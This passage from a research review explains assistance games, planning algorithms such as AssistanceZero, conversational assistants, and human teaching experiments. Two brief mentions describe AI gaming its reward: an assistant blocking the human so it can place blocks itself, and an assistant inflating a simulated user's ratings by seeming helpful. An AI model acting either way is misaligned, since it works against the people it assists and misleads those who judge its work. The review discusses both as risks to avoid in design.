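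Some games offer no such safe choice. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Either pairing of buttons and objects works equally well if both players expect it, though matching the colours seems natural. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Their equations have no term for this tendency, and the researchers leave the choice between fixed points to future work.

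The result can depend on where the reasoning starts. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations generally have several solutions, and that specifying how the teacher initially chooses examples is enough to select one. Suppose people who aren't trying to teach press the matching button 60% of the time. With β = 2 in the teacher's formula, each round of reasoning squares the odds, so the share of matching presses rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then above 99%. If the share starts at 40%, the same process leads to the reverse convention, and if it starts at exactly 50%, it stays there and the buttons remain meaningless.

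Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise treat the literal human as the focal point from which both players reason. Off-belief learning, a related method for training teams of artificial agents, also starts from a literal level. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that agents at the first level interpret past actions only by their literal content, while agents at later levels infer more from them. These approaches help only if both players start from the same literal behaviour and the game does not leave them with a tie.

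Another approach avoids arbitrary conventions. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. If nothing distinguishes the nine, choosing among them at random earns 1/9 on average, so both should pull the tenth. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) trains agents to find such solutions by randomly relabelling equivalent parts of the game, so that the agents cannot learn to rely on a particular label.

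People do rely on labels, however, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid special conventions fail with partners who use them. Removing arbitrary conventions can also leave the players with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore adds a signal from the situation, namely what both agents are attending to. In the button example, a shared glance at the blue object could clarify a request that the buttons alone leave ambiguous.

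The robot can also choose a convention and teach it to the human. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) takes this approach for robots steered by joystick, where several equally easy ways of moving the stick could convey the same goal. The robot interprets the stick according to one of them and adjusts its own motion to reveal which one, while still helping with the task. The robot can't reliably infer what the human wants until the human has learned how it interprets the stick's movements.

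## Computing good strategies for both players

One can find an optimal pair of policies by hand for a kitchen with two recipes, but larger games need an algorithm. Comparing every possible pair is far too slow, so most research has looked for parts of the search that an algorithm can skip.

### From two players to one planner

Suppose two agents cooperate and each makes observations that the other cannot see. A policy must give an action for every sequence of observations its agent might make. With two actions, two possible observations per step and 5 steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sequences, so each agent has 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion. With 10 steps there are 1,023 sequences, and the number of policies per agent has 308 digits. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that the general problem of finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms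 for it take doubly exponential time.

An assistance game is easier because both players see the state and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore use a 2013 method by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis to replace the two players with one imaginary planner. The planner sees only what both players see, so it does not see θ. At each step it gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ. For example, it might tell the robot to prepare meat, and tell the human to prepare tomatoes if they want soup and bread if they want a sandwich. The human follows the rule, and the planner learns about θ from the human's action.

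This planner faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so it has |S|·|Θ| possible values. For example, a kitchen with 100 world states and 2 recipes has 200 possible hidden states. In the general two-agent problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent had privately observed, which grows at every step.

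The planner has the same information as the robot, so they have the same belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and this belief. With two possible recipes, the belief is a single probability, so the robot needs to keep track of only that probability and the current state of the cooking.

The reduction also requires the players to share a reward. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI coach for drone racing. The learner tries to fly well now, with the coach's help, while the coach tries to improve how well the learner would fly alone. Because these objectives differ, Wang and colleagues could not treat coaching as an assistance game.

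### Too many rules to search

The planner still has a very large number of options at each step. If the human has |Aᴴ| actions, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for mapping θ to an action, and the planner can pair each rule with any of the robot's |Aᴿ| actions. In the kitchen with meat, bread and tomatoes, each player has four actions, counting doing nothing. The planner therefore has 4² × 4 = 64 options with two recipes and 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 with six.

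The options also multiply over time. An exact POMDP algorithm compares conditional plans, which each specify an option now and a further plan for each thing the planner might see next. In a smaller kitchen with two ingredients and two recipes, each player has 3 actions and the planner has 3² × 3 = 27 options. A two-step plan needs one option now and another for each of the human's three possible actions, so there are 27 × 27³ = 531,441 plans. If the planner chose only the robot's actions, there would be 3 × 3³ = 81 plans.

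Malik and colleagues showed that the planner only needs to choose the robot's actions. The human knows θ, and each candidate plan specifies how the robot will respond to each human action, so the planner can calculate what the human should do for each θ.

Consider the three-ingredient kitchen with two rounds. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat first. In the second round it will prepare tomatoes if the human began with tomatoes or bread, and bread if the human began by waiting. If the human acts as well as possible in the second round, their first action leads to these rewards:

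| Human wants | Meat | Bread | Tomatoes | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The planner picks the best action in each row. It calculates 2 × 4 = 8 numbers instead of comparing 16 rules. With six recipes, it would calculate 24 numbers instead of comparing 4,096 rules.

Malik and colleagues built this step into the Bellman update, the formula that works backwards from the last step to find the value of each plan. Let σ be a robot plan that starts with action aᴿ, and let σ(aᴴ) be the plan the robot follows after seeing the human do aᴴ. The modified update is

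V(s, θ; σ) = R(s; θ) + γ·max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)·V(s′, θ; σ(aᴴ)),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The algorithm has already worked out the values on the right, because they belong to later steps.

Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal. Because the players share a reward, the human's best rule for a fixed robot plan is to pick the highest-valued action for each θ. The action the human would choose under one θ does not affect the reward under another, so the planner can treat each θ separately.

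They timed the standard and modified updates on the two-ingredient kitchen:

| Recipes | Planner's options, standard | Planner's options, modified | Time, standard | Time, modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

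On a computer with 16 GB of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one with three recipes. This speedup is much larger than the factor of 27 by which it cuts the options at each step, presumably because the savings compound from step to step. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

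For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues adapted an approximate algorithm that samples possible futures instead of listing every plan. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the modified version earned an average of 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 for the standard version. Both averages had a wide spread of about 0.2 either way.

The maximum in the update assumes a perfectly rational human. One can replace it with an average over noisily rational choices, as long as the human in the model still takes the robot's plan into account.

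Even with the exponential saving, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this kind of planning too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is working with it. Their own one-round method takes time proportional to |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴿ|, a product of only 32 for the three-ingredient kitchen with two recipes. The method first checks whether the game is action-separable and returns no solution if it isn't.

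### Planning against a fixed human model

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and looked only for the assistant's best response to it. This problem is again a POMDP, but the human is now part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' earlier model of assistance.

They set the problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The goal is to build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. The human and the assistant can both move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, placing and breaking blocks of ten types, including air, so each has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The reward is 1 for an action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint and −1 for one that takes it further away. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20. If a planner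 gave the human a rule, that rule would need a separate entry for each goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant built almost nothing. If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so a guess gains points on average only when p is above 50%. Early in training most guesses are wrong. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions helped, so the assistant mainly learns that building loses points.

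Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so it can place them itself.

Their solution, an algorithm called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the reward and next state that follow each action. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden goal and the next state depends on what the human does, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict the goal and the human's actions. For the goal, the network estimates the probability of each block type at each location, which takes 11,000 numbers rather than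 a separate probability for every possible house. These are enough to compute an action's expected reward, because each location scores separately.

They tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training, with a simulated human that imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
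| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained assistant did just as well without searching before each action, so its advantage over PPO came from how it had learned, not from extra computation during the test.

All of this depends on the human model, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, and one of these approximated noisily rational choice. Both finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, and both predicted people's next actions poorly. Three models imitated recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. They predicted single actions much better, but their small errors accumulated, and they finished only 30–41% of a house in ten minutes. The last three combined imitation with a search for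 reward, a method called piKL. They finished 66–75% and predicted actions nearly as well as the pure imitation models. Across the full set of simulated humans, assistants trained with the piKL models worked best and those trained with the two reinforcement learning models worked worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. After a practice round, each built the same house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break similar ones.

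The imitating assistant was a weak competitor because it learned from only nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues meant it to represent the first stage of the process companies use to train chatbots. They did not test the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The trial therefore shows that a best response to a good human model can help real people in a large game, but it provides little evidence about how that approach compares with RLHF.

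### Learning a strategy by playing

The methods described so far compute a strategy before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead ask whether a human and an assistant can learn good strategies over many rounds. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the 2016 game, the assistant sees this reward, but it does not see what a different response would have earned.

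If the human's preferences θ can take N values, and the human has M_H actions and the assistant M_A, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) joint policies. Ten values of θ and four actions per player give 4¹⁴, or about 268 million. As in Malik and colleagues' method, fixing the assistant's policy determines the human's best action for each θ, so only the assistant's response to each human action has to be chosen.

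We can treat the assistant's policy as a set of pairs, each matching a human action with the assistant's response. The human chooses whichever pair is best for the current θ. Adding a new pair helps a set at most as much as it helps any subset, because the larger set may already contain something nearly as good. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can maximise them approximately.

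Suppose the human has one of six equally likely preferences and can send only two signals. The assistant can pack box A, which suits preferences 1 to 3, box B, which suits 4 to 6, or box C, which suits 2 to 5. An algorithm that picks the best single box and then the best addition will choose C first, and then A or B. That pair serves five of the six preferences, while A and B together serve all six.

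Finding the best selection of this kind is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that this limit also applies to assistance games, because every maximum coverage problem can be written as one. It holds even when the game has a single round, the prior is known, and one planner controls both players. A method that always finds the exact optimum, like that of Malik and colleagues, therefore cannot be fast on every game. But the limit concerns the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

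The guarantee for learning uses the same fraction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define

assistance regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight) − (reward earned),

with both rewards totalled over T rounds. Their algorithms keep the expected regret to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, with a running time polynomial in the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds. If the best joint policy would earn 0.9 per round, the players are sure of an average of at least about 0.57 in the long run. Before that, the bound on their shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

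To reach this rate, the human privately runs an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes strategy, then plays the human's part of the plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and adapts whenever the human changes strategy. If they also agree on a code in advance, the human can announce a new strategy through a sequence of actions. This lowers the regret to about √T, so halving the bound on regret per round takes only four times as many rounds.

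The preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must not depend on what the players do. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the previous rounds, no algorithm can keep the average shortfall from the best joint policy close to zero. In one game with three preferences and two human actions, the players lose at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round. The guarantee therefore does not cover people whose preferences depend on what the assistant has already done. It also does not cover long tasks under one fixed θ, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues name as a possible extension.

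### Assistants that use language

A chat assistant acts by writing sentences, and its user's goal could be almost anything. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that solvers such as Malik's and AssistanceZero do not work with goals and actions in natural language. They define a conversational assistance game in which θ describes what the user intends, and they fix the user's policy by having a language model play the user.

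The REVOIR method requires no training. At each turn, a language model proposes several readings of the user's request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates two options, asking a question or acting immediately, and chooses the one with the higher net expected reward.

Suppose two readings are equally likely, the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking the user a question lowers the payoff by 0.2. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.5, and asking has a payoff of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong action with a penalty of only 0.1, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should act at once. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR made this adjustment when they allowed corrections with a small penalty in a question-answering task.

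On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The users were also language models. For realism, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a model of the user that differed from the one answering its questions.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed training language models in an assistance game. One language model would receive a description of a task and play the human. The assistant would have to help without seeing the description, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge knows the task, the assistant would gain little by convincing the simulated human that it had succeeded when it hadn't.

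Several recent projects use much of this design. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a simulated user with an assistant that learns when to guess, when to answer several interpretations and when to ask, depending on the penalties it is given. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants by reinforcement learning on whole simulated conversations, with a judge that has information about the user's goal that the assistant lacks. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a user simulator, then freezes it and optimises the assistant against it, the same order as in the Minecraft study. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses simulated users who leave out information on which the reward depends, which makes the hidden part of θ larger.

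The source of the reward determines how close such training comes to an assistance game. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares ratings from the simulated user with ratings from an outside judge. An assistant trained on the simulated user's ratings can increase its reward by seeming helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to remove this incentive by giving the judge the true task.

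### Only one player can be programmed

The imaginary planner in the 2016 paper gives instructions to both the human and the robot, but a company that sells a robot controls only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the human's strategy from an optimal pair might help train people to teach better. The robot's strategy is optimal only if the person acts as the planner assumed.

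Malik and colleagues' exact solution requires the person to work out the best reply to the robot's plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantees require more, because the person must run an optimisation algorithm and, for the faster rate, share a code with the assistant. Two artificial agents could meet these conditions, but a person doing an everyday task such as cooking dinner will not.

Using a fixed model of the human requires nothing of the person, but the assistant is only as good as the model. Eighteen recorded sessions were enough to build a useful model of people building small houses. Conversation varies far more than house-building, and recordings of past users cannot show how people will behave once they have adapted to a new assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing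 language model may fit a narrow part of the conversations people have, and fail with real users.

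## How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

An assistance game predicts that someone who will benefit from a robot's later work will demonstrate a task differently from how an expert would perform it. Most of the evidence on whether people do so comes from simple computer games in which one person moves a marker around a grid and another person or a learning algorithm tries to infer what the first one knows. People change their behaviour in some of these games, but in others they mostly perform the task as an expert would.

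### A model of showing

*Showing versus Doing* compares two kinds of demonstrator. One is simply doing the task and chooses each action by the noisily rational formula. The other is showing the task to an observer, and chooses whole paths by what the observer would conclude from them:

P_show(path | R) ∝ P_obs(R | path)^α.

Here P_obs(R | path) is the probability an observer would give the true reward function R after seeing the path, if the observer assumed the demonstrator was only doing the task. The exponent α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths. With α = 1, this is the formula for the pedagogic human in Milli and Dragan's levels of reasoning.

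The paper's supplement proves that a shower can prefer one path to another even when both reach the goal equally fast. Suppose someone starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, and the goal is one of the two top corners. If the goal is the top left corner, a doer can go left and then up, or up and then left. But someone heading for the top right corner might also go up first and then turn left by mistake, whereas they would rarely start by going left. With some illustrative probabilities for the doer, the formula gives:

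| Path | Doer's probability if the goal is top left | Doer's probability if the goal is top right | Observer's belief in top left | Shower's choice, α = 1 | Shower's choice, α = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, then up | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 48% | 77% |
| Up, then left | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 42% | 23% |

(With α = 1, the shower ends in the wrong corner the remaining 10% of the time.)

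The formula has no separate term for the penalties along a path, so when extra steps carry little penalty, the model predicts that the demonstrator will loop, repeating an informative move several times before finishing.

### Showing a goal and showing a reward function

In the first experiment, 59 people moved a marker to one of three possible goals. The experimenters told everyone where the reward was. People in the doing group earned a bonus for reaching it. In the showing group, the bonus depended on the performance of a partner who saw their moves but did not know where the reward was.

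For two of the goals, one approach is more informative than the other under the model. For example, someone heading up and to the right should go up first, because going right first also fits a goal in the lower right corner. Each of these goals came up three times, and the showing group took the more informative approach 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for the doing group. The showing group did this even though every path ended at the goal and so revealed its location anyway. On the way to the third goal, the showing group also swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

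The second experiment tested whether people can teach a rule that applies elsewhere. A marker had to reach a yellow square worth 10 points, and white squares were worth 0. Orange, purple and blue could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. All 58 participants first practised learning from feedback which colours were safe and applying what they had learned to a new grid. They then gave a demonstration for each of the eight reward functions, knowing which colours were safe.

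The showing group knew that a partner would watch their moves without seeing the points, then play on a different grid. They also knew that the partner's points would add to their own bonus. The grid had to be different because, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action*, if the partner had to repeat the same task, the best lesson would be an efficient performance to copy.

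| Average | Doing | Showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of coloured squares visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits spent on coloured squares, after reaching the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero if someone visits only one colour and rises as visits spread evenly over several. All three differences are statistically significant, and the last is by far the largest. People in the doing group took efficient routes, while those in the showing group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured squares when white ones were available, and moved back and forth where two safe colours met.

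Carelessness alone does not explain these detours. The model of a shower fitted the showing group's moves better than the model of a doer, even when the doer model was allowed whatever level of randomness best fit the data. In a later analysis of each participant separately, adding a motive to inform greatly improved the fit for the showing group but did not significantly improve it for the doing group (p = 0.15).

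The two groups earned the same number of points. Neither safe squares nor extra steps reduced the score, so teaching took only time. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when they give up almost nothing by doing so, whereas the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concerns a human who gives up reward to teach.

*Showing versus Doing* also ran a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood IRL, on the demonstrations. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, and the weights it learned were closer to the true ones when the demonstrations came from the showing group. The same was true of demonstrations generated by the two models. The paper presents this gain in a chart, without a number or a significance test in the text, so its size is hard to judge. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, so a robot can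 benefit from teaching even when its algorithm doesn't account for it. The next section covers a reanalysis of these demonstrations that tests whether a robot would learn more if its algorithm did.

### Acting on the world and on beliefs

A model that chooses among whole paths cannot easily handle chance events or weigh points against information. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with one that plans step by step. The demonstrator keeps track of both the state of the world and the observer's belief, and each step earns

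R_show = R + κ(b′ − b),

where R is the ordinary reward, b and b′ are the observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the step, and κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about informing. If a step onto a dangerous square costs 2 points and raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.8, it is worthwhile on its own only if 0.3κ is more than 2, so κ must exceed about 6.7.

*Communication in Action* distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes does both, because he wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn. The demonstrator in this model values improving the learner's beliefs for its own sake, whereas in an assistance game a better belief is valuable only if it improves what the robot does. The demonstrator may therefore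 keep teaching after the learner knows enough to act well.

Ho and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people could lose points by informing a partner. Eighty participants moved a marker to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 points for landing on a red square. Green "jumper" squares could carry the marker two squares instead of one, and so over a red square. Participants knew whether the jumpers in each round were strong, working three-quarters of the time, or weak, working a quarter of the time. Those in the showing group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind they had.

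An observer can learn how strong a jumper is from how often its jumps succeed and from people's decisions to attempt them. Trying to clear a red square has an expected penalty of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so people who are only doing the task should attempt it more often when the jumper is strong.

Suppose they would attempt the jump 60% of the time with a strong jumper and 10% of the time with a weak one, and the observer initially thinks both kinds are equally likely. If the jump fails, an observer who only counts successes and failures lowers the probability of a strong jumper to 25%. An observer who also considers the choice to attempt it starts from odds of 6 to 1 in favour of strong, then divides them by 3 because a weak jumper is three times as likely to fail. This gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. An observer can therefore learn from a failed jump that the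 jumper is probably strong, but only by considering the intention behind the attempt.

The showing group made 0.71 more jumps per round than the doing group, and the odds that a jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Simulated demonstrators who planned for a counting observer also jumped more often, but did not take more risks. Only those who planned for an observer who reads intentions both jumped more often and took more risks, as people did.

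This is better evidence than the experiment with coloured squares that people will sacrifice reward to teach, though the sacrifice was small compared with what teaching could gain. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so a jump with an expected penalty of 2.5 points was worth the risk if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

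### What observers learned

To find out whether showing helps human learners, Ho and colleagues gave each of the 464 demonstrations from the coloured-square experiment to new observers. Each observer watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. The experimenters told half the observers that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show that person the colours. They said this whether or not it was true, to separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of expecting it. *Communication in Action* reports the same test for the jumper squares, with 320 observers.

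| Effect on the odds of a correct answer | Coloured squares | Jumper squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator was showing, not doing | × 1.5 | × 2.3 |
| Observer expected to be shown | × 1.14 | No effect |

Suppose an observer judges a colour correctly 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) after watching someone do the task. Watching someone show how to do it would raise this to 82% (4.5 to 1), while expecting to be shown would raise it only to about 77% (3.4 to 1). Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator, as in Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen.

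With the coloured squares, expecting to be taught raised people's confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Actually being taught raised it about as much (3.3 points) but improved their accuracy far more. According to the theory, observers who expect a lesson should draw stronger conclusions from what the demonstrator avoided, and these conclusions should be right more often if the demonstrator really was teaching. Expecting a lesson should therefore help more with real lessons than with ordinary performances, but the experiment did not detect such a difference.

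Ho and colleagues suggest that the jumper task left observers little to interpret because they had only two possibilities to tell apart. Expectations can matter more when an action is otherwise puzzling. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012) in which an adult tidying a table put a magnetic block on some paperclips. The adult did this by apparent accident, on purpose without engaging the child, or after saying "Look, watch this". The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with them when the adult had said "Look, watch this", and their efforts did not detectably differ between the other two conditions. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

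### Teaching a virtual robot

The learner in these experiments was another person, but in the small kitchen trial by Malik and colleagues it was a virtual robot. The "student" robot, which was programmed to assume that the person was teaching, had a clear advantage only with five recipes.

The participants' opinions were less mixed. Most preferred the student robot, and nine of the twelve found it easier to work with. Participants also rated it significantly higher for fluency, contribution, trust, capability and predictability. One said it made him feel more "understood". These ratings are hard to interpret because participants knew which robot expected to be taught, and that knowledge alone may have made it seem more attentive.

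The experimenters told participants how the robots differed so that they could adapt to each one. Many said they did not adapt, so they may also have been teaching the robot that did not expect to be taught. However, Malik and colleagues measured whether the team made the right meal, not how informative each choice of ingredient was, so the only evidence of teaching is what participants reported. Each task also lasted only two rounds, which Malik and colleagues note may have made teaching easier than in a longer task.

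### Showing compared with telling

People can often explain what they want in words, so it is useful to know when a demonstration teaches better. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two in a game where a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects. An object's shape and colour indicated its value, from −10 to 10 points, but the learner did not know which shapes and colours meant which values. After each of ten levels, a teacher who could see the values either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Only some teachers could also see the shapes and colours.

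| Learner's average final score | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only the values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, and people who could see the values for themselves averaged 168. Chat was therefore almost useless when the teacher could not see what the learner saw. Teachers who saw the colours could write that pink circles were good, while the others could only make remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help on the next level. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher saw the colours, because the learner could see which objects the teacher picked up and look for the pattern.

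Most teachers played as well as they could, which is a problem for the theory. Both players knew that the teacher's score did not count, so a teacher could have picked up a single object to draw attention to it, or deliberately taken a bad one. But the teachers' scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone with the values in view, and the less successful replays showed no clear teaching strategy either.

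Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) found the same in a larger study, *Show or tell?*, where 75% of 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score. Teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners struggled to work out moderately complex rules from the demonstrations.

The 2023 study also varied the complexity of the rule. The objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. A simple rule might make all blue objects good, while a harder one might make solid pink and hollow blue objects good. In the first experiment, with 416 people, the advantage of language grew with the complexity of the rule. In the fitted model, language multiplied the odds of classifying an object correctly by about 1.2 for the simplest rules and about 3.6 for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. A second experiment, with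 568 people, confirmed that language loses its advantage when the teacher cannot see the features that define the rule.

People taught through their actions in the coloured-square game but mostly gave expert performances in this one. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since the showing group in the coloured-square game knew exactly which facts their partner needed. That group also had only three colours to convey and no eight-second limit. In this game, people may also have thought an expert performance was good enough, because each level's new layout gave the learner fresh evidence. But the demonstrations closed only about two-fifths of the gap between untaught learners and players who could see the values, which left plenty of room for better lessons.

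### Untrained people and physical robots

People teaching a physical robot must also produce a movement that it can learn from, and some demonstrations fail before any learning begins. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people taught a robot arm by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or making gestures. About 4% of their demonstrations could have damaged the equipment if the robot had replayed them.

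Demonstrations that complete the task can still teach a robot poorly. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first tested this in simulation, using only demonstrations that succeeded. A robot that learned to grasp an object from 30 consistent demonstrations succeeded 87.5% of the time. Its success rate fell to 10% when the demonstrations varied in path, and to 2.5% when they varied in grip angle or timing.

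The researchers then recruited 20 novices. Half trained with a headset that displayed a corridor for the movement, the right angle for the grip and a speed bar. The other half practised just as much without these cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without the cues, and the researchers trained a separate robot policy on each person's 30 demonstrations of each task.

| Robot's success rate | Trained teachers | Teachers who only practised |
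| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting a prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before training | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Moving two objects in order | 55% | 0% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

Ninety practice demonstrations made no difference without the cues, presumably because practice alone does not show people what the robot will learn. Generic warnings during recording, such as those about speed or collisions, did not help much either. Ten other novices who received these warnings taught robots that succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects.

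This robot imitates movements and does not infer a reward function, so the study does not test the theory directly, but it does show how much a good lesson depends on the learner. In the coloured-square game, the better teachers varied their behaviour to show which colours were safe. For this robot, uncontrolled variation made the demonstrations poor lessons, though it could learn two different routes around an obstacle when people demonstrated each one separately. Someone who demonstrated as the showing group did would probably teach it badly. The theory assumes that the human can predict what the robot will conclude, and these novices could not do so until they learned from the cues what kind of demonstration it needed.

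A robot can also guide its teacher by choosing which demonstrations to ask for. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot arm requested demonstrations that started close to the goal at first, then gradually further away. In a study with 26 people, this took less of their time and led to fewer failed attempts than another method in which the robot also chose the requests. Afterwards, people who had followed the easy-to-hard sequence taught better without guidance, on familiar and new tasks.

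People still need training when they state rewards directly. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 novices scored eight movements of a robot arm that had to reach a target. The ideal score depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, but not on its direction, a rule the researchers call counterintuitive. A large movement that landed exactly on the target could get the lowest score, because large movements can damage the robot. Showing participants both their own score and the ideal one improved the robot's learning by 89% on the task they trained on and by 70% on a new one.

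## When the robot misjudges whether it is being taught

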